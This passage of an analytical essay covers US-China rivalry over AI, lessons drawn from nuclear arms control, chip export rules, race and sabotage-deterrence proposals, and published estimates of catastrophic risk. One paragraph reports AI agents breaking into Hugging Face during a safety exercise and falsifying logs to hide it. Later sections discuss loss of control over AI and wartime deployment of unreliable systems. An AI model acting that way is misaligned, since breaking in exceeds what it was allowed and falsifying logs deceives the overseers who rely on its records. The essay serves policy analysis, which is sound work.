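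The programme did not resume when relations improved. In 2003 the American secretary of state called ties with China the best since Nixon's visit. Hecker found his Chinese counterparts willing to resume, but the general in charge wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and neither the Bush nor the Obama administration sent the letter. Hecker's Chinese contacts explained that Cox's accusations had humiliated their weapons scientists, whose families suspected their work was copied.

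Less sensitive cooperation continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises workshops that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020, largely on preventing nuclear terrorism. In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training centre together, and it opened near Beijing in 2016. Pan dates the turn away from cooperation to 2018, when the first Trump administration heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China over concerns about theft and military use.

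The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) says strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement". NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts together at the same training centre on 28 and 29 July 2026. According to Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, the participants agreed that people must stay involved in every decision AI supports inside nuclear facilities. They also agreed that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, should have the money and authority to govern these uses of AI, and that nuclear facilities should be off limits to military attack.

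The experts spoke for themselves, so nothing they said binds either government. Hecker cites an assessment by Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, that years of similar dialogues improved understanding of doctrine and terminology but produced no lasting change in policy. Such dialogues do preserve contacts, which RAND thinks may be critical to later cooperation.

This history suggests that a working relationship can stay broken after the tension that broke it has eased. Hecker founded the programme and had reason to defend it, but a lack of common interests doesn't easily explain the stalemate over one word, since both countries wanted to keep nuclear material from terrorists.

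### Where the comparison with AI holds

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI and found that few recommend copying a nuclear institution outright. Researchers also use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what fails, and to make bold ideas respectable by pointing out that a president's advisers once seriously proposed giving away the bomb. Critics say that the technologies are too different for useful lessons. Hatz answers that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI can itself be instructive. That is a good defence of studying the history, but it means that a successful nuclear treaty is weak evidence that a similar AI treaty would succeed.

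The largest difference is that nuclear material is easier to measure than AI software. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one. Inspectors can weigh the material and measure its enrichment. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while weapons typically use about 90%, so a measurement can distinguish a peaceful plant from a military one. There is no equivalent measurement for AI software. Someone can copy a trained model in minutes, and the same model might write advertisements or help plan a cyberattack.

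Specialised chips are the closest AI equivalent to uranium because they are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Hatz reports Mauricio Baker's argument that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as difficult as checking compliance with nuclear treaties if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that a leaked model escapes the controls altogether. A limit on chips also becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer of them.

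Private companies lead AI development, while governments owned nuclear technology for its first decades. This makes secrecy harder, but a treaty would have to bind more people. Governments could regulate those companies at home before any treaty existed, as they regulate nuclear power stations. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that the economic value of atomic energy was unclear in the 1940s. AI already has uses across the economy, so restrictions would cost much more, and many firms and customers would oppose them.

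How far an accident would spread also affects whether rivals cooperate. A reactor accident can contaminate neighbouring countries, but most of the harm usually falls near the plant, and an accidental nuclear explosion would threaten other countries mainly by starting a war. If advanced AI escaped human control, the harm might not stop at a border, which would give each side a stronger reason to make the other's systems safe than it ever had with warheads. But the danger from AI is harder to demonstrate. When the UN debated the Baruch Plan, the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown what nuclear weapons could do, while Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks of AI as subtler and more dependent on theory. Physicists in 1946 could also compare two quantities of energy and conclude that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and nobody has an equally firm calculation for a highly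 capable AI.

Limits on nuclear weapons were easier to accept in 1972 because a state that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful. Some strategists propose that states deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. The threats would be meant to create such a point by force.

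### An inspection agency for AI

The most common proposal in this literature is an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders suggested something similar in 2023. Supporters want the agency to set safety standards, do research, inspect developers and help countries share the benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose race model appeared earlier, would adapt the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that a few states develop the most advanced AI under agreed rules and share its benefits with the rest. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that member states regulate their own developers, share the benefits and jointly restrict chip supplies to non-members.

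Hatz lists the main objections to using nuclear agreements as a model for AI. Software changes faster than diplomats can write rules, and countries disagree about how dangerous AI is. The IAEA's enforcement has been patchy. Before 1991, its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. A club of advanced states would also repeat the inequality that non-nuclear states have complained about since 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues think rivals will see a proposal that locks in one country's lead much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

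The IAEA is also a weak model for an AI agency because it mainly checks that states without nuclear weapons are not making them. It has never had the right to inspect the American or Chinese laboratories that design warheads, while an AI agency would have to inspect the leading developers themselves. The closer precedent is the inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted at each other's missile bases, four decades after the Baruch Plan.

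Boudreaux and colleagues expect no broad agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. If AI follows the nuclear timetable, that could take a long time, since the superpowers did not sign even the hotline agreement until after the Cuban missile crisis. Supporters of an agency can answer that work should start early because inspection methods take years to build. Researchers can develop ways to count chips or verify a training run before any government has agreed to use them.

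Public opinion might help rivals reach agreement on AI. In a YouGov poll that NTI commissioned with a partner, 85% of registered American voters supported working with China to reduce the risks of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe found that public support for controlling atomic energy was also wide in 1945 and 1946, but that it weakened quickly when people became alarmed about spies and secrets.

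## Rivalry over AI since 2022, and whether it could bring war

The nuclear record suggests that hostile governments can make narrow agreements about a danger they share. The United States and China have competed openly over AI since 2022 and have sometimes discussed its risks, so there is now a short record of how their safety policies and talks changed as relations worsened or improved.

### Four years of chip controls and talks

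On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces. It extended the rules to weaker chips and more machinery on 17 October 2023, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Two weeks later China sent a vice-minister to Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where both China and the United States signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

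American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI. They discussed technological risks and global governance, and China protested against American restrictions on its AI sector, according to *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that relayed Chinese radio. Neither government announced a second round before Joe Biden left office, but in November 2024 he and Xi Jinping stated that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

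American policy changed when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He cancelled a 2023 order by Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, warned a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In July the White House published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

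Trump's policy on chips was less consistent. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped Biden's last chip rule, which would have required licences worldwide, but kept the restrictions on China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In September it extended its export blacklist to firms at least half owned by companies already on it. After trade negotiations with Beijing, it suspended that change for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). The administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best.

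Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold talks called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026, quoting the White House summary). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, specialists discuss what the channel might cover. An obvious case is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Reuters had reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

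The United States tightened its chip controls again in November. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). About 760 H200s would provide that much, while developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

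The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed there that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would be a much narrower promise. Either version covers more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

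### Tension abroad or politics at home

These years fall into three periods, according to who was president and how well the two governments were getting on.

| Period | Relations | American safety policy | Talks between the two on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, Biden | Poor | Developers must share test results | Bletchley, Geneva, statement on nuclear use |
| 2025, Trump | Trade war, then a truce | Order cancelled | None announced |
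| 2026, Trump | Three friendly summits | Companies asked not to slow down | Dialogue, incident channel, military AI |

US-China relations were bad both under Biden and in early 2025, but the safety order ended only when the president changed. Relations then improved under Trump and the talks resumed, but he was still as keen to move fast. Before the September summit he said of the technology, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The simplest reading is that American safety rules depended mostly on who was president, while relations with China had more effect on whether the two governments talked.

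That reading rests on very little evidence. AI became far more capable over these years, and the break-in at Hugging Face might have led to talks in 2026 however good or bad relations were. The talks of 2023 and 2024 also began while relations were poor. No president in this period favoured safety rules while relations were friendly, so nobody can tell whether warmer relations would have strengthened those rules. Most importantly, the two countries never came close to war in these years, so their behaviour is evidence about competition but gives little idea of how they would treat AI safety if they expected to fight.

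The November rule also shows how domestic disputes can shape what looks like foreign policy. The Commerce Department announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Bessent had publicly described differences with the commerce secretary after spying allegations at Nvidia. The rule's timing, three days before a summit, seems to owe more to a dispute in Washington than to hostility toward China, though a Chinese official could reasonably have seen it as a hostile act.

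Companies also have their own reasons to talk about China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban, but Congress did not enact it. OpenAI, in its advice on the government's AI plan, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the argument survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

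In April 2025 the European Commission declared its aim of becoming a global leader in AI and stressed competitiveness, though no one expects Europe and the United States to go to war over AI. Commercial competition alone can evidently produce this kind of language. Rivalry with China probably still makes the argument more persuasive to legislators who care about defence and would otherwise vote for regulation, but nobody has measured how many votes it changes.

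### Whether there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, largely agree. They argue that the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing, and that a government determined to win would not have let China buy H200 chips. They add that some who promote the story may believe it, but that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare this to past cases in which interested groups exaggerated foreign threats.

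Those who think a race is under way can point to Alibaba, whose head has called artificial general intelligence (AGI) the company's main objective. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chip industry, though he thinks it is many years behind. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

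Much of the dispute over whether China and the United States are in an AI race comes from using the word "race" in two senses. Chinese and American companies are plainly competing to sell better AI, and both governments want the advantages it brings. In a race to superintelligence, each government would expect the winner to control the loser. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that there is little public evidence that China is in this second kind of race. But public evidence can be incomplete, as the secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed, and a country that is behind has good reason to praise restraint whether or not it is racing.

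Even a false claim that an AI race is under way could start one. *Against racing to AGI*, an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out the logic with example payoffs. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The numbers show only each state's order of preference, and the paper argues that they leave out the dangers of racing.

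Suppose that racing carries a 30% chance of a catastrophe worth 0. Racing alone is now worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, less than the 3 for mutual restraint, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. But if the rival races, racing is still the better choice, since it is worth 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and holding back is worth 0. Each side's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the most hopeful of the race models. An American government that persuades itself that China is racing will race, and China may then conclude that it has to.

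### The case for speed

The best-known advocate of racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who published *Situational Awareness* in 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI can do AI research, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. The leader could then use its AI to design weapons and missile defences good enough to disarm a nuclear rival with little harm to itself. On these assumptions, it matters enormously that a democracy gains that lead first.

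Aschenbrenner also argues that a comfortable lead would improve safety, because the leading country could use a few months of it to make its systems safe. A country only just ahead could not pause without risking its lead. He thinks that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer to share the benefits with China and leave China's government alone, in return for limits on dangerous AI. A rival with no hope of winning would have little reason to gamble. Race models give this some support, since closely matched rivals often take the greatest risks.

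The history of the bomb is less encouraging, since the Soviet Union did not agree to the Baruch Plan despite the American monopoly. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack first and Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

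*Against racing to AGI* fairly sets out other arguments for developing AI quickly. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to make them safe, and AI could itself help with that work. If so, slowing all AI development would improve safety less than it seems. AI that cures diseases sooner would also save lives. These are reasons to make progress, but they apply equally to a country with no rival, so they don't show that anyone should try to beat China.

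In the Perry World House volume on AGI and international security, the Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the less common argument that faster AI development could make relations between the powers more stable by reducing uncertainty. Governments now have to guess what advanced AI will do for a rival's armed forces, and they may prepare for the worst. Experience with the technology would replace some of the guesswork, much as satellites ended American fears of a large Soviet lead in missiles.

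Whether this would help depends on what the two sides learned. If AI added little to military power, or if one country were far ahead, knowing this might calm them. If they learned that they were level and that the next few months would decide everything, that could alarm them. Rendall and colleagues also complain that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often misleading, and faster progress gives testers less time to improve them. Kreps's argument is strongest for a period in which capabilities grow quickly and then level off, and nobody knows whether they will.

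### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues think racing would expose the United States to three dangers. It might lose, since at most one side can win. The race might cause a war, which could become nuclear. And people might lose control of the AI, in which case neither country would win.

The last danger worries them most. A race would tempt developers to cut corners, as in the race models, and would take time and money away from research on keeping AGI under control. It would also make the rivals more secretive, so outsiders could not debate the risks and scientists in the two countries would find it harder to work together. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who fear a rival enough might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". Arthur Compton later said that his limit for the atomic bomb had been a few in a million.

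They doubt that governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence forever, because better algorithms will eventually let people build it on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in safety research, which a country can do alone and then share with its rivals, since no state gains if a rival loses control of an AI. This needs no treaty, but companies in a hurry might not use the results.

### Attacking a rival's AI programme

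A race might lead one side to start a war before the other can win. States have often fought because they expected a rival to become stronger, and a government that took the dominance doctrine seriously might think it had only months left to defend itself. James Fearon's argument that hidden nuclear forces would survive even advanced AI is a good reason not to panic, but it would only reassure a government that believed it.

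A rough calculation shows what such a government would have to weigh. Let q be the chance that the rival's programme gives it a decisive lead, L the loss if that happens, and s the chance that an attack would prevent it. Let w be the chance of nuclear war if the state attacks, b the chance of nuclear war if it doesn't, and W the loss from such a war. Leaving aside other costs, an attack looks worthwhile if

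s × q × L > (w − b) × W.

Suppose the state thinks that q is 10% and s is 30%, and that losing the race would be half as bad as a nuclear war. The left side is then 1.5% of W. If the state expects no war otherwise, it should attack only if the chance of starting a nuclear war is below 1.5%, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would probably carry a higher risk than that. If its spies then reported that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, and q rose to 80%, the state would accept a risk of up to 12%. It is conceivable that a leader would take that risk, since Kennedy, by his own estimate, ran a much higher one over Cuba.

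Tension raises b, the chance of nuclear war if a state does not attack its rival's data centres. Suppose, as an invented example, that w, the chance of war if it does attack, is 2%. A state that sees no other danger of war should hold back. If it believes there is already a 1% chance of nuclear war, attacking adds only one percentage point, and the attack looks worthwhile. But tension also raises w, because a rival that expects war is more likely to treat a raid on its data centres as the start of one. If w rises as fast as b, tension makes no difference to the decision, and nobody knows which would rise faster.

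Past cases suggest that states are reluctant to attack nuclear powers. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted at a strike on China, which by then had a few weapons, but never carried it out.

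Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts. They cite a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They also think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This second reason is weaker now that Trump calls all AI "superintelligence", though his use of the word doesn't prove that he expects AI to disarm China.

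*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that threats of attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks on model training, and go as far as bombing data centres. Each state would know this and so would not try. The paper also calls on governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

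Mutual sabotage of AI only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Satellites can see a missile launch, but a rival may not notice a breakthrough in software, and there is no agreed point at which an ordinary training run becomes a bid for dominance. Sabotage is also a much milder punishment than the destruction of cities, because a state can rebuild a data centre and may have kept a copy of the model elsewhere. The Stuxnet computer worm, which came to light in 2010, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on to install many more. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticise the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

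Supporters could answer that sabotage only has to cause delay. If the leader is a few months ahead, a delay of a few months is enough for the others to catch up, and espionage might also close the gap without damaging anything. That is a fair reply when the gap is small, but it is weaker when a programme is already improving itself, which is the case the scheme is meant to prevent.

MAIM could itself also increase tension. States would have to spy on each other's data centres constantly and plant the means to disable them, and the victims would have to guess what else the intruders were after. A government that feared sabotage would hide its work or move it under military guard, which would make its rival more suspicious and shared safety research harder. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that the spying will happen anyway and that clear rules would make it less dangerous. Nuclear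 powers learned to tolerate each other's satellites, but they had decades to do so.

War over AI might also begin in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would raise the chance that a crisis there becomes a war. The chip industry could also discourage both sides from fighting, because a war would probably wreck the factories that everyone depends on. American export controls weaken that deterrent a little, since China has less to lose from the factories' destruction if it can't buy the best chips.

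The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues put the chance of a Chinese invasion before 2030 at 25%. If rivalry over AI raised that chance to 30%, the same expert's figures imply that the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would rise from 5% to about 5.4%. The causal effect would be smaller, because those figures also reflect what an invasion would reveal about risks that already existed. No forecaster has published an estimate of how much AI adds to the chance of an invasion.

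## Attempts to measure how much tension adds to technology risk

Nobody has measured how much tension between nuclear powers adds to the danger from new technology. A few researchers have estimated something close to it, using models whose inputs are mostly their own judgements. The results are most useful for showing which of those judgements matter.

### Ord's risk factors

Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, counting every cause. People usually divide that total by cause, so that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI each have a share. Ord also cuts it another way, which he explains to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Imagine a button that would rule out war between great powers for a century and change nothing else. The size of the risk factor is the difference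 the button makes:

total risk in the world as it is − total risk in the same world without the factor.

Ord guesses that this button would remove about a tenth of the total, which is one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. He expects the gain to come from closer cooperation between states and less building of weapons. He treats the Cold War as a cold version of a great power war, so his figure covers long hostility without fighting as well as war. It is probably the closest published estimate to the effect of tension, though it does not separate tension from war. Since he puts the risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%, nearly all of the 1.7 points must come through other dangers. Brian Tse had made the same case without numbers in a 2018 talk, saying that great power war would make the development of unsafe technology more likely.

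Risk factors overlap, so their contributions may not add up to the total risk. Suppose an AI disaster has a 2% chance of happening and requires both hostile governments and careless developers. Removing either factor would eliminate the full two percentage points of risk, so adding their contributions would count the same risk twice.

How much a factor adds to risk is also different from how much of the risk comes from scenarios where it is present. *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, published by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, cites the philosopher William MacAskill's claim that most of the risk comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. This claim is compatible with Ord's tenth, though it sounds far more alarming. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a hot or cold war this century, and the total risk is 17% with one and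 15% without. The overall risk is then 16.6%, and about 82% of it comes from the scenarios with a war. Yet ensuring that no such war happened would lower the risk only to 15%, a cut of about a tenth.

Ord says that his estimates for particular dangers are personal and could each easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, argues that even this margin is too narrow and that Ord does not make clear what his 10% for "unaligned" AI covers. He may mean only systems that pursue their own goals, or also include people who use obedient systems to seize power and AI that upsets nuclear deterrence. Hostility between states probably affects misuse and deterrence most directly, so the size of the factor depends partly on what Ord counted.

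### Clare's model

In 2022 Stephen Clare estimated that great power war brings a 1% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe before 2100. He guessed the probability of each step along several paths and multiplied them, rather than guessing the total directly. He forecasts a roughly 35% chance of direct great power conflict by 2100.

In one path, a war becomes nuclear, the smoke causes a severe nuclear winter, and the winter ends humanity's prospects. Luisa Rodriguez had estimated an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter. Clare thought about 5% was more reasonable, because of the dispute over soot.

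Two other paths begin after the fighting. The winner might permanently impose its values on the whole world, helped by surveillance technology or leaders who never die. Clare gave a 1% chance to a worldwide totalitarian takeover after a war and a 1% chance that it would then become permanent, or one in 10,000 overall. He put the chance that a second disaster would wipe out a weakened humanity at about the same level, since such disasters are rare and he expected a quick recovery. He had assumed that the development of dangerous technology would more or less pause during the recovery, but agreed this was questionable when a reader objected.

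Clare attributed more than 99% of the risk in his model to weapons that nobody has invented yet. He thought it more likely than not that military research would produce such weapons, and noted that the United States, China and Russia were spending about $100 billion a year on that research. The historian Ian Morris estimated that the war-making capacity of Western nations grew fifty-fold during the twentieth century, though he called this a guess. A government that was losing a war might field a weapon before it understood the effects, even though no government would want to use one that endangered everyone.

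The table shows Clare's ranges for this path and an illustrative value from each. The example also assumes a 60% chance that someone invents such a weapon. Clare put that chance above 50%.

| Step | Without a great power war | With a great power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the weapon | 60% | 60% |
| A state deploys it | 15% (range 5% to 30%) | 50% (range 30% to 70%) |
| Deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 2% (range 0.1% to 15%) | 4% (range 0.5% to 25%) |
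| All three steps | 0.18% | 1.2% |

If w is the chance of a great power war, the total risk is

w × 1.2% + (1 − w) × 0.18%.

The total is about 0.54% with w at 35% and about 0.28% with w at 10%, so making war that much less likely would roughly halve the risk. If war were impossible, the risk would still be 0.18%, because states can deploy dangerous weapons in peacetime. On these numbers, war accounts for about two-thirds of the 0.54%. Clare's 1% to 2% seems to include the peacetime risk, so it is not quite the same quantity as Ord's 1.7 points, which count only the risk that would disappear if the factor were removed.

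The example gives a lower total than Clare's because it uses values from the lower part of his ranges. The high values in a range such as 0.5% to 25% pull its average up. If his ranges for the last step cover the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the average chance of catastrophe after deployment is about 4% without a war and 7% with one, and the total rises to about 1%.

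### Tension that never becomes war

Clare's model leaves out the effect of tension that does not end in war. He thought hostility would make cooperation harder and speed up work on dangerous technology, but he was too unsure of the size of the effect to choose numbers. He was also not certain that tension increases the risk overall. A frightened state may invest in defences, which can protect people from accidents as well as attacks. States that distrust each other may also adopt different policies, so they do not all make the same mistake. He suggested that Covid-19 could have been worse if every country had followed a policy like the American one.

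How far these arguments hold depends on the technology. Vaccines and disease surveillance that a state developed out of fear of a biological attack would also help after a laboratory leak. Stronger computer security might contain a state's own AI as well as keep out spies, but most defences against a rival's AI would do little if the state's own AI escaped control. Differences in policy between countries protect people when each country bears the results of its own choices, as it largely does with lockdown rules. When one country's failure could harm everyone, more variety may only make it more likely that some country chooses badly.

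The missing path could be as large as everything in the model. If tension raised Ord's 10% estimate for AI by a tenth, to 11%, it would add one percentage point, as much as all the other paths together at the bottom of Clare's range. If its defensive side effects lowered the AI risk by a tenth instead, the reduction would roughly cancel the point added by the other paths. Founders Pledge, where Clare did most of his research, lists seven effects of competition between great powers on catastrophic risk, which work by making war or accidents more likely or by spreading dangerous technology to more states. It too considers the size of these effects, and in some cases their sign, very uncertain, though it expects them to be important overall.

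In his later profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare puts the chance that a war directly ruins humanity's long-term future this century at 0.05% to 2%. This estimate also excludes any harm from the breakdown of cooperation. The range is wide partly because two methods give very different results. A statistical model of past wars by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller gives each war at least a one in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, or about 1.5% over 50 wars. Adding up rough estimates for five routes to extinction, such as nuclear and biological weapons, gives 0.025%, a sixtieth of that. Clare thinks 1.5% is too high, and he is probably right, because it depends on extrapolating to a war more than 100 times as deadly as the Second World War.

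In the profile, Clare also doubts that reducing tension is the best way to reduce the risk. He guesses that lowering the chance of conflict is at least ten times as hard as lowering a specific risk, such as a biotechnology disaster, by the same amount. Calmer relations would reduce five risks at once, but five times the benefit for ten times the effort is half as much benefit per unit of effort, so he advises most people to work on a specific risk. This comparison treats the five risks as equally important, whereas in his 2022 model nearly all of the danger came from new weapons.

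### Smaller wars

Several academics disliked Clare's model, partly because it left out smaller states. A crisis in the Balkans led to the First World War, and a small state could also invent or release a dangerous weapon. Clare excluded smaller states for practical reasons and because he expected most of the risk to come from the great powers.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang question that expectation in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026). They consider civil wars, proxy wars, wars between smaller states and wars in which only one side is a great power. They ask whether, as AI becomes more capable, such wars are a much smaller source of catastrophe than great power war, or whether the gap might be less than tenfold. They test whether these wars increase the likelihood of great power war, the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and the expected harm from losing control of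 advanced AI.

Two models cover the link to great power war. Model A follows a single conflict as it grows:

rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of de-escalation).

Model B covers the general damage that smaller wars do to relations between the powers:

effect of smaller wars on stability × rate of great power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war.

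In Model B, an effect of 1 means smaller wars don't change the risk, and 1.2 would mean they raise it by 20%. Kempkey and colleagues label both models' results as the probability of great power war given a smaller war, but Model A starts from a rate, so its result is an expected number of great power wars per year.

They supply no numbers, so an invented example has to show how Model A behaves. Suppose that two wars a year start in places where great powers have interests, that one in ten draws in rival powers, that one in ten of those begins to escalate, and that diplomacy then fails 5% of the time. The result is

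2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1% a year.

If AI-generated disinformation and faster weapons made diplomacy fail 10% of the time, the risk in this example would double, from 0.5% to 1% per proxy war. The historical record contains too few proxy wars to show such a change. Dozens took place during the Cold War, and none became a war between the superpowers. If there were 40, the rule of three puts the chance per proxy war below 7.5% with 95% confidence, which is consistent with either figure.

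Kempkey and colleagues argue that the Cold War record reflects successful crisis management more than low danger. They cite Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which great powers had promised to defend an ally. The promise failed to prevent escalation in 41% of them. The superpowers coped with such crises partly because they had hours to decide and well-used channels for communicating, and AI might weaken both. The paper also gives a fair account of the opposite view. States use proxies to avoid fighting each other directly, as Russia did in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and relations with NATO became far more dangerous when Russia gave up that approach and invaded in 2022.

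For terrorism, the paper multiplies the rate of attempts by their chance of success and the severity of the harm. It finds the best evidence for the spread of practical skills from battlefields, such as the rise in drone attacks by Mexican cartels from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. But that rise came before reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones, and the skills that have spread so far are human ones, not knowledge of AI.

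These judgements are about the direction of change, not its size. Kempkey and colleagues use the scale of probability words that British intelligence analysts use, in which "likely" stands for a range of percentages. When they call an increase in the success of terrorist attacks "highly likely", they mean they are confident that the rate will rise, whether by 1% or tenfold. The scale was made for single events that either happen or don't, and they admit that it fits gradual changes poorly. They also judge each path separately, although some paths may reinforce each other and others may share a cause, which would then be counted twice. All the judgements depend on smaller states and armed groups getting hold of highly capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not try to forecast whether that will happen.

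They regard the link to loss of control over AI as the most speculative and do not put numbers on it, because numbers would look more precise than the evidence allows. They describe three ways the link might work. A government at war might deploy an unreliable system in a hurry. It might give the system wider powers because it is short of officials. In a war zone, outsiders might not notice a system misbehaving, or might have no safe way to shut it down. Each has a plausible counterargument. Commanders may prefer predictable weapons because a failure in battle does so much harm, and safety measures may turn out not to make AI slower or weaker.

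The paper concludes that there is little support for a large gap in risk between small wars and great power wars when it comes to escalation and terrorism, and that people who believe in the gap should have to defend it. That goes a little too far, because the paper does not estimate the risk from great power war and so cannot compare the two, and the plausible mechanisms it lists are compatible with a gap of any size. It does make a good case that some of the danger Clare assigned to the great powers begins elsewhere. One of the shared causes it identifies is how threatened the great powers feel, which is close to tension. If a war in Sudan or the South China Sea makes Washington and Beijing more afraid of each other, a resulting catastrophe could be counted as an effect of both smaller wars and tension.

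### Feedback and guesses

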